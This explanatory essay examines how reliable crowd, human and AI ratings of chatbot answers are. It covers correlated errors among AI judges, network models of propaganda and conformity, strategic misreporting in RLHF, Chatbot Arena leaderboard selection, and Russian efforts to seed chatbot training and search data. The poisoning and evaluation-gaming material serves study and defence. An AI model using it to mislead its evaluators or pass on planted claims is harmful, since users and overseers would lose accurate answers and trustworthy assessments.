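That result is impressive for people who hadn't read the articles, but the standard was fairly low, because the correlation between the fact-checkers' own ratings averaged only about 0.62. The study also used those ratings to judge accuracy, so it couldn't detect a mistake that the fact-checkers and the crowd both made. Political balance helps with errors that push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, but not with errors they share.

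A later test by William Godel and colleagues was less encouraging. Ordinary people and fact-checkers rated 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Simple averages of the crowd's ratings and machine-learning models trained on them both performed worse than the professionals. Both methods did best when they used only ratings from people with high political knowledge. Timing may explain part of the difference from Allen's study, because fewer people have had a chance to read that a new story is false.

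### What raters agree on and what they miss

Studies of chatbot ratings often report how often raters agree, partly because agreement is easy to measure. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), three people each compared 400 pairs of answers. They could declare a tie, so guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters 59.7% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time, as one would expect if some of the individual raters' quirks cancelled out. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a fourth person matched the majority of three others in 62.7% of 500 comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), which used different data, agreement approached 80% on 300 samples.

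Agreement between raters doesn't directly measure their accuracy. If two raters err independently on yes-or-no questions and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 80% would then mean that each is right about 89% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. If they share misconceptions, they could agree just as often and be much less accurate.

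Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight highly rated reward models to check Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of paired chatbot replies in which a person has marked the more helpful or less harmful one. For about 26% of the pairs, no more than three of the eight models gave the person's choice the higher score. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog, but all eight models gave a higher score to the one that recommended a bed and toys.

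Three members of the research group then relabelled 160 of the pairs, with the added options of calling both replies good or both bad. By majority vote, they reversed the original choice in 25% of cases and called both replies bad in another 25%. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yeh and colleagues drew a quarter of their sample from pairs on which all eight models rejected the original choice. Such pairs make up only 7% of the data, so the 25% reversal rate isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

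Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements among the three labellers to a clear mistake. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmful, 29% to different criteria, such as speed against precision, and 28% to requests that were a matter of taste. When labellers disagree for these last three reasons, a majority vote shows only which preference is more common.

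*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater's choice often expresses no real preference. A rater choosing between two itineraries for a city she will never visit may pick the longer one. If enough raters do this, the average measures the effect of length. The paper therefore recommends that developers check whether ratings measure preferences before debating how to combine them.

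Factual errors are a cleaner test because they don't depend on taste. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
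|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in exactly the wrong order. Even if every error they marked was real, they found only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half of those in cautious ones.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In a related experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and the workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But they earned only 60 pence for checking a pair of answers against seven kinds of error. Although the instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, that was far too little pay for the time it would have taken to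 look up every claim.

The researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased checkers. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but people probably still trust a confident tone. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds and observed that the participants relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. If that is typical, shared error grows on the questions where a developer would most want extra raters.

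### Are AI judges more independent?

A panel of AI judges looks like a good way to get independent votes, because the judges are cheap and a developer can choose them from competing companies. In *TaP*, AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would imply that each was about 95% accurate.

Kohli tested whether AI judges make errors independently, using nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. On 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

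All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even after adjusting for some pairs being harder than others. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, which were wrong 37% of the time.

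Obvious remedies did little. Models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Removing a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases.

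The effective number rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed. This check matters because people often disagree about these sentences, so Kohli's main result may reflect departures from popular opinion rather than errors. The effective number was 2.0 on a separate test in which the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice didn't come from the hundred people. On that test, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%, although a developer would need to know the right answers to tell which judge was best.

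Kohli also estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison can't show that people share fewer misconceptions than models do. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred for each pair, so no actual group of people answered all the questions. Kohli also treated the majority label of those hundred people as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

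Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, such as finding planted faults in programs and in solutions to school mathematics problems. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer barely helped, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Combining votes from different model families worked better, but the models still shared many errors.

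Li and Hai's theory explains why a larger committee can't remove these. They treat each judge's verdict as the result of a score with two parts, one common to all the judges and one of the judge's own. In a large committee the individual parts cancel and the common part remains. For judges who are each right with probability p, the error of an unlimited committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Here ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it doesn't belong in the formula for effective votes. Li and Hai measured an average of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. With that value, judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time as a committee, however many of them voted.

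A developer who can't make the judges more independent can still change how many approvals she requires. If letting a faulty program through does more harm than rejecting a good one, a bare majority is too lenient. On questions they hadn't used to set their voting rule, Li and Hai reduced a committee's mistakes, weighted by severity, by about 16% compared with majority voting. Roughly four fifths of the reduction came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, and the rest from accounting for errors the judges shared.

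## Do communities find the truth when some members mislead?

A majority vote combines what people already believe. People in a community can also gather new evidence, share it and change their minds, so a mistake that most of them make at first doesn't have to last. *Network epistemology* uses mathematical models to study how beliefs spread among people who share evidence. In its simplest models, honest communities usually find the truth. But someone with an interest in the outcome can mislead the people who rely on such a community, even without lying.

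### The Bala–Goyal model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the standard model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to scientists. Suppose doctors can prescribe an old drug, which they all know works for 50% of patients, or a new one. They know that the new drug works for either 55% or 45% of patients, but they don't know which. (It is 55%.) Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. Every round then has three steps:

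1. Each doctor gives the drug she thinks is better to a fixed number of patients, say ten.
2. She tells the doctors she is connected to how many of her patients recovered.
3. She uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update her confidence on her own results and on those she has heard.

Results from the old drug teach nobody anything, because everyone already knows how well it works. For results from the new drug, Bayes' rule comes down to

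new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(recoveries − failures)

Suppose a doctor is 60% confident that the new drug is better, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She gives it to ten patients and three recover. That is four more failures than recoveries, so her odds fall to 1.5 × (0.55/0.45)^−4, or about 0.67. She is now about 40% confident and goes back to the old drug. Her reasoning is correct, but a drug that works 55% of the time will still help three or fewer patients out of ten about 10% of the time.

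Other doctors' results can offset her bad luck. If a colleague reports seven recoveries out of ten in the same round, the two results cancel and she stays at 60%. But if every doctor's confidence drops below 50%, nobody prescribes the new drug, no new evidence about it arrives, and the community keeps the worse drug for good. O'Connor and Weatherall report in *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread* that communities settle on the worse option less often than on the better one. They add that people in the model tend to do better together than alone, since a lone doctor who starts out doubting the new drug would never collect the evidence that could change her mind.

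### When hearing less helps

In 2007 Zollman reported, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, that more communication can do harm even when everyone in the model reports honestly. Suppose the unlucky doctor has five colleagues who are each between 55% and 68% confident in the new drug, and each of them sees five recoveries out of ten, which leaves their confidence unchanged. If all five hear her result, they all drop below 50% and nobody tests the new drug again. If the six doctors are connected in a ring, so that each hears only from the two beside her, three doctors give up on the drug and three keep testing it. Those three may later produce results that persuade the others to return to it.

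In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but more often agreed on the truth. He later found that strong initial opinions, which take more evidence to shift, have a similar benefit. In both cases, some people keep testing an option that others have abandoned too early.

Several philosophers took this as a reason to limit communication among scientists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with other numbers and found that limiting communication helps only under a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. With six people who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected network shrank to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 53%. The advantage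 also shrank when people ran more trials per round and, generally, when the community was larger. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the truth and the fully connected network found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

So hearing less helps only when evidence is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that even then, a community would do better to run more trials, recruit more people or deliberately test options that look inferior. A network can also be too sparse. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated the model on real patterns of contact between people. Communities agreed on the wrong option only in the fully connected network and only on harder problems, but some random networks split into separate groups, and a small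 group whose members all started out wrong had no way to learn otherwise.

The case for sparse networks is weaker still if some members are dishonest. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased members try to win the others over regardless of the evidence. In that work, better-connected communities were more successful.

### A propagandist who shares only real results

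Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added two kinds of people to the model. *Policymakers* run no trials, start out doubting the new option, and update their beliefs on what some of the scientists tell them. A *propagandist* sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse than the old one. The propagandist doesn't fabricate results or influence the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists still reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

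The propagandist succeeds because honest research produces plenty of misleading results. If a drug works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will have fewer than five recoveries. The formula above depends only on each study's score, which is its recoveries minus its failures. The average ten-patient study scores +1, but those with fewer than five recoveries average about −3. If twenty scientists each run one study a round, about five studies will be unfavourable, with a combined score of about −16. A policymaker who sees those five and also listens to ten of the scientists gets about +10 from the scientists, for a total of about −6, so on average she moves further from the truth every round. She would have to listen to at least sixteen of the twenty to make progress.

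In that calculation, as in the main version of the model, she counts an unfavourable study twice if she hears about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. If she ignored the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also found that the propagandist was weaker when policymakers didn't double-count.

Larger studies give the propagandist much less unfavourable evidence to use. Only about 13% of hundred-patient studies will have fewer than fifty recoveries, and a fixed budget also pays for fewer large studies. With money for 1,000 patients, scientists could run 100 small studies, of which about 26 would be unfavourable, or ten large ones, of which one or two would be. The unfavourable large studies would have about a tenth of the total weight of the unfavourable small ones. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies,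 or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them. They also want universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they produce, since this encourages small studies.

Hiring more scientists, by contrast, can make things worse if each policymaker still listens to only ten, because the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more unfavourable results. A long scientific debate can also help him, because he moves policymakers toward his view in every round in which his evidence outweighs what they hear from scientists. The slow agreement that protects scientists from error in Zollman's model can therefore harm the public.

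Propagandists can also run their own studies. One who can afford 1,000 trials does best to divide them into 1,000 single-patient studies and publish the roughly 450 failures. One large study would have less than a one in a thousand chance of favouring his side. But sharing other people's results costs less, is harder to detect, and in many cases works better.

Journalists can unintentionally have a milder effect of the same kind. In another version of the model, policymakers get all their information from a reporter who presents one study from each side every round. With ten-patient studies, such a pair scores about +0.5 on average, compared with +2 for two studies picked at random. The policymakers still learn the truth, but much more slowly.

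All this assumes that policymakers take what they receive at face value. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that they could instead adjust for the selection, and an example using the model's numbers shows how much that might help. Say a policymaker knows that there are twenty ten-patient studies and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable one. She would expect about ten unfavourable studies if the new drug were worse and about five if it were better. Receiving five is therefore evidence for the drug, by about 15 to 1, whereas the same five studies taken at face value would be evidence against it, by about 21 to 1. But she can make this adjustment only if she knows how many studies there were, and a propagandist has good reason to hide that from her.

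### What the tobacco record confirms

Weatherall and colleagues modelled what American tobacco companies did in the 1950s. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway had reconstructed those events from documents released in lawsuits. In 1953 doctors at Sloan-Kettering reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. That December the heads of the largest companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. In 1954 the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and questioned the rest. The companies, whose own research had already linked smoking to disease, also paid for studies and published those that suited them.

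The documents confirm that an industry deliberately used both of the propagandist's methods, but they can't establish how much of the delay in regulation these methods caused. Change might have been slow anyway, because smoking was an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave politicians a lot of money. The model includes neither habits nor donations, and its policymakers still go wrong. That makes it more plausible that selective evidence mattered, but the size of its effect remains unknown. The history also isn't an independent test of the model, because the modellers designed the propagandist to fit it.

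The model does not cover one of the industry's methods. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His results were not due to chance, so larger studies would not have removed them. His findings helped the companies by drawing attention to another cause of the disease.

### Conformity and the Semmelweis case

Communities can also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them. In the conformity model of Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, people want to do what their neighbours do as well as what works. They value each option at

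expected success rate + k × (neighbours using this option − neighbours using the other)

where k is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose k is 0.02 and a doctor's four neighbours all use the old drug. She will switch only if she thinks the new drug's success rate is more than 16 percentage points higher (2 × 0.02 × 4). If she correctly believes that it works 55% of the time, she keeps prescribing the old one. Her neighbours then never see the results that might have persuaded them.

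In simulations of ten-person communities, 96% agreed on the better option when members had no wish to conform, but only 55% ended up using it when k was 0.1. At that level, four neighbours outweigh a difference of 80 percentage points between the options, so whichever option happens to be popular at the start usually wins. Weatherall and O'Connor confirmed this by adding more options. When k was 0.5, communities settled on the best of three options 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%, about the same as choosing at random.

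Conformity can also lead people to act against their beliefs. Everyone in a community may use the worse option even though some of them know it is worse, and an observer who counted only their choices would see a consensus. If the community contains close-knit groups with few links between them, the groups can settle on different options and keep using them.

Weatherall and O'Connor apply the model to Ignaz Semmelweis, who took a post at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1846. About 10% of the patients there died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door, where midwives trained. In 1847 Semmelweis suggested that student doctors were carrying particles from corpses to their patients. Deaths fell sharply after he made the students wash their hands, but his colleagues still rejected the practice.

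The case confirms that experts can reject a correct and well-supported idea even when no propagandist is involved. It doesn't confirm that conformity was the reason, and Weatherall and O'Connor name two other explanations. The doctors may have thought Semmelweis a quack and discounted his data, or they may have found his idea so improbable, given their theories of disease, that even good evidence wasn't enough. In the drug example, a doctor who gave the new drug one chance in a thousand of being better would need results from about 350 patients, on average, before she thought it as likely as not. More data would eventually persuade a doctor who merely thought Semmelweis's idea improbable, but it would have little effect on one who already believed him and was afraid to stand out, or on one who thought he made up his figures.

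### Distrust of people who disagree

In *Scientific Polarization*, the same two philosophers modelled the last of these explanations. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, assume that people treat evidence as less certain the more they disagree with whoever supplies it. This isn't a foolish habit, since scientists have to judge how reliable their colleagues are, and someone who seems to have been wrong before may well be careless. When one person reports a result to another, their rule works out as

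new confidence = old confidence + (1 − m × d) × (change if she fully trusted the result)

where d is the difference between the two people's confidence and m is how quickly trust falls as they disagree. Once m × d reaches 1, she ignores the result completely.

Let m be 2, so that people ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 50 percentage points or more. A doctor who is 60% confident in the new drug sees seven out of ten patients recover in each of three rounds, and reports all the results to a sceptic who starts at 30% confidence.

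| After round | Doctor's confidence | Sceptic's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 1 | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 46 points |
| 3 | 94% | 43% | 51 points |

The sceptic would have reached 83% if she had fully trusted the results. Instead she is stuck at 43%, because the gap between her belief and the doctor's has passed 50 points and she will ignore everything else he reports. Each result moved her in the right direction but moved the doctor further, so she gave the next one less weight.

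Everyone in these simulations hears everyone else's evidence, so the divisions don't come from isolation. Across the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, about half the communities ended up permanently split, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong option. They caution that these shares depend on the settings. Their real-world example is a dispute about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on each side want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but many regard the other side's evidence as the work of quacks or people paid by industry.

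Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In a later version, people who agree on one topic trust each other's evidence more on unrelated topics. Communities then split into factions that disagreed about every topic. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that this could help explain why Americans split along party lines over whether hydroxychloroquine was effective against COVID-19.

### Testing the models

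Some of these results depend less than others on the modellers' assumptions. In many kinds of model, temporary disagreement helps communities solve hard problems, and the pattern of communication matters little when the problem is easy. Distrust also generally slows communities down. It did so in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations even when nobody ignored anyone completely, and *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found the same delay in variations on their model. Permanent division depends more on the assumptions, because it requires people to disregard others completely once their beliefs differ enough. If they keep even a little trust, the community eventually agrees, though it may take a very long time.

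Conformity did harm under almost all the settings that Weatherall and O'Connor tried. In one exception, people sometimes ignored their neighbours and used the option they privately preferred. A strong wish to conform could then improve choices in a fully connected community, because it kept people from agreeing too soon. Conformists in Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams's model always reach the truth eventually, whereas those in Weatherall and O'Connor's can stay wrong forever. *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (2018) cites simulations in which well-connected groups sometimes found better solutions than sparse ones when members copied the majority.

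Laboratory experiments support some of the models' broad predictions but fewer of their assumptions about individuals (reviewed in Zollman 2025, *Beliefs and Social Networks*). In one well-known design, each person privately draws a few marbles from a bag and then announces in turn whether she thinks it holds more red or more blue. If the first three people all announce red, a fourth who drew two blue marbles and one red should also announce red, since the others' announcements outweigh her own draw. Everyone after her should reason the same way, so their draws add nothing to what the group knows. The group can then settle on the wrong colour even if its marbles taken together pointed to the right one. Experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, but people didn't reason exactly as the theory assumes. Some trusted their own marbles more than they should have, so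 their announcements gave later participants new information.

In two other experiments, where people learned from their neighbours in a network, many participants adopted the majority view around them instead of applying Bayes' rule. *Networks* (2016) also reports that field experiments fit a model in which people average their neighbours' beliefs. Unlike the agents in the Bala–Goyal model, then, real people often mistake a repeated opinion for new evidence.

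In the experiments closest to Zollman's effect, groups searched a large set of possible solutions. Limiting what participants could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's result, because people tried more varied solutions. That supports the general idea, but the groups weren't comparing two drugs with similar success rates. Zollman describes no experiment with a propagandist, and he notes that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested.

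The evidence for conformity is more direct. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people who heard their peers give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about 30% of the time. Robert Baron and colleagues later found that on easy tasks, people conformed less when the task was important and they earned money for correct answers. On hard tasks, higher stakes made them conform more, presumably because they were unsure and hoped the others knew better.

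Critics also complain that the models are too idealised to guide anyone. Real scientists rarely choose between exactly two options, one of them perfectly understood, and they can't read each other's confidence as a number. Rosenstock and colleagues, who build such models themselves, point out that to choose the best network, a community would have to know how different its options are, which is what it is trying to find out. Nothing in a real laboratory corresponds neatly to the model's quantities, so they think only results that hold under many different assumptions should inform advice. Other philosophers hold that the models show at most how something could happen. Weatherall and colleagues reject this for the propagandist model, because historical records show real companies doing what the propagandist does.

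That reply seems right about the mechanism. Simple arithmetic shows that selecting real results can mislead people who take them at face value, whatever the network looks like. But the records don't make the simulated percentages any more realistic, so neither the 55% nor the 40% is an estimate of how often real communities get things right.

### From scientists to raters

People who rate chatbot answers rarely form a community like the one in these models. They run no trials and usually don't see each other's evidence, so findings about who should talk to whom mostly don't apply to them. They are more like the policymakers, who form their beliefs from evidence that other people gathered and selected.

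Suppose fifty raters check a chatbot's correct claim that a supplement relieves back pain. Of the twenty honest studies on it, five happen to be unfavourable. A rival manufacturer has pushed those five to the top of the search results, where a chatbot that searches the web might find them too. If every rater reads only the first page, most will probably mark the claim as false. Fifty more raters would not help, because they would read the same five studies. In the model, policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists, so a developer would probably gain more by giving raters different sources to read than by adding raters.

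Research on biomedicine offers some evidence for this. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) summarises an earlier study, by the same researchers, of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Centralised communities, in which a few scientists had worked together on several of the papers, were much more likely to rely on the same literature and methods, and their claims were much less likely to hold up in later experiments. The researchers put this down to a lack of independence. The comparison with raters is loose because raters don't run experiments, but they can depend on shared sources at least as heavily as scientists do.

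Letting raters see the majority's view may not make up for their isolation. In an early model of Zollman's, where each person had one private piece of evidence and couldn't share it, people often became more accurate by adopting the view of most of their neighbours. This worked, as in the jury theorem, because each opinion reflected separate evidence, which raters who have all read the same page mostly lack.

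Training could also reproduce the trap in which everyone stops testing the better drug. If raters reject a correct answer, developers train the chatbot to stop giving it, and raters may never see that answer again. The doctors in the model escape if one of them happens to keep prescribing the new drug. A developer would have to retest rejected answers deliberately, for example by checking a sample of them against evidence the raters hadn't seen.

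## Can ratings and sources be protected from manipulation?

A manufacturer who picks the studies that raters read can lead fifty careful raters to reject a true claim. Interested parties can also misreport their own ratings, choose which scores the public sees, or tell a developer which answers count as neutral. Defences exist against much of this, but most rely on an honest majority or on disagreement between camps, so they help less when nearly everyone shares the same error.

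### Raters with a stake

RLHF in effect averages what many raters want, so raters can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two raters, here called Ada and Ben. Ada cares only about brevity, and Ben cares only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. The system picks the answer with the higher average value.

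| | Ada's reported value | Ben's reported value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both honest, answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Ada exaggerates, answer A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ada exaggerates, answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both are honest, the system picks A. Ada then pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, which cuts her reported value for A to zero and leaves her reported value for B unchanged. The system switches to B, which she truly values at 0.75, compared with 0.5 for A. B is worth nothing to Ben, so the average of their true values falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The loss can be larger with more raters. For one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single dishonest rater makes the result almost worthless to the whole group.

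A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best available choice, measured by the raters' average satisfaction.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule can select any of three or more options and nobody can gain by lying, the theorem implies that one voter decides alone. Suppose one of ten raters decides alone, and her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other nine. The average satisfaction is about 0.1. If another answer was her close second and everyone else's favourite, it would have averaged almost 1. The same bound applies to rules that involve chance.

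This is a worst case. If the ten raters mostly agree, developers lose very little by letting one rater decide. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how much developers would lose in practice.

The proposed remedy is to use medians. If three raters say that the ideal answer has 100, 200 and 600 words, the average is 300, and the third rater can raise it to 400 by saying 900. The median stays at 200 however high a number she gives. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median weight on each feature (such as brevity), and then choose the policy that does best under a cautious interpretation of the data. Raters can still gain slightly by misreporting, because the estimates contain errors. The possible gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes,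 so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

This gets around the theorem only by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently. Ada and Ben's choice violates that assumption, since their two answers trade brevity against sources. The method also needs many comparisons from each rater. Its quality guarantee contains a term that grows with k√(d/n), so if the number of raters doubles, each may have to make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

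Taking the median also doesn't help once more than half the votes are on the wrong side, as they were when the food-supplement manufacturer supplied a fifth of all the votes.

### Public rankings

Most paid raters have little to gain from any particular answer, but companies whose models compete on Chatbot Arena have a strong interest in the results because journalists, customers and investors pay attention to its rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

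"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly reports that a few large companies privately tested many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta had 27 variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and the votes measured each one with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. This distortion comes from selecting which score to publish, so it can occur even when every vote is honest, just as every study was honest in the propagandist model.

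Companies also had unequal access to the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. This inequality matters if companies train on the data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. Retirements can distort the scores because the ranking uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched directly.

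LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test models privately. It points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It also says that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

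On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead over another is expected to win 51.6% of their comparisons, while one with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%. If LMArena is right, private testing could change the order of closely ranked models but wouldn't make a weak one look strong. LMArena is also right that choosing the best of several variants helps users when the variants really differ. But new votes correct the score only after the launch, when much of the press coverage has already appeared.

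Part of the dispute is over which models count as open. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared there less often than its rivals. LMArena depends on people trusting its ranking.

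LMArena did make changes. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, dated September 2025, a model's score is marked as preliminary if it rests on votes cast before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. LMArena also promises a public list of retired models. The policy doesn't adopt Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. LMArena still shares private results only with the provider, so readers can't tell how many attempts a high score took.

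### Sources that chatbots and raters share

Because raters and chatbots often search the same web, someone who fills it with false stories can mislead both. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers (investigations summarised in *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

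Audits disagree widely about how well this works.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard sells data about unreliable sources and false claims, potentially to AI companies, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need such data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, criticise the report for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Working from two countries, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, while 8% linked to a Pravda site, and most of those disputed the claim or called it unverified.

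The results of later audits vary even more. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers, published the highest figures in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

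| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

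The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. GDI deliberately chose *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Alyukov and colleagues found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Almost all of the 34 links to Pravda sites in their audit came from narrow questions about details that only those sites covered.

Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 2% of its answers on ordinary topics and 70% of its answers on data voids. An auditor who takes half her questions from each will report 36%. If only one in a hundred real questions concerns a data void, users will see propaganda in about 2.7% of answers. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes ordinary use. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real mix of questions. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda* estimates that people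 in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. That figure comes from multiplying survey results, search trends and other rough estimates, so it may be far too high or far too low.

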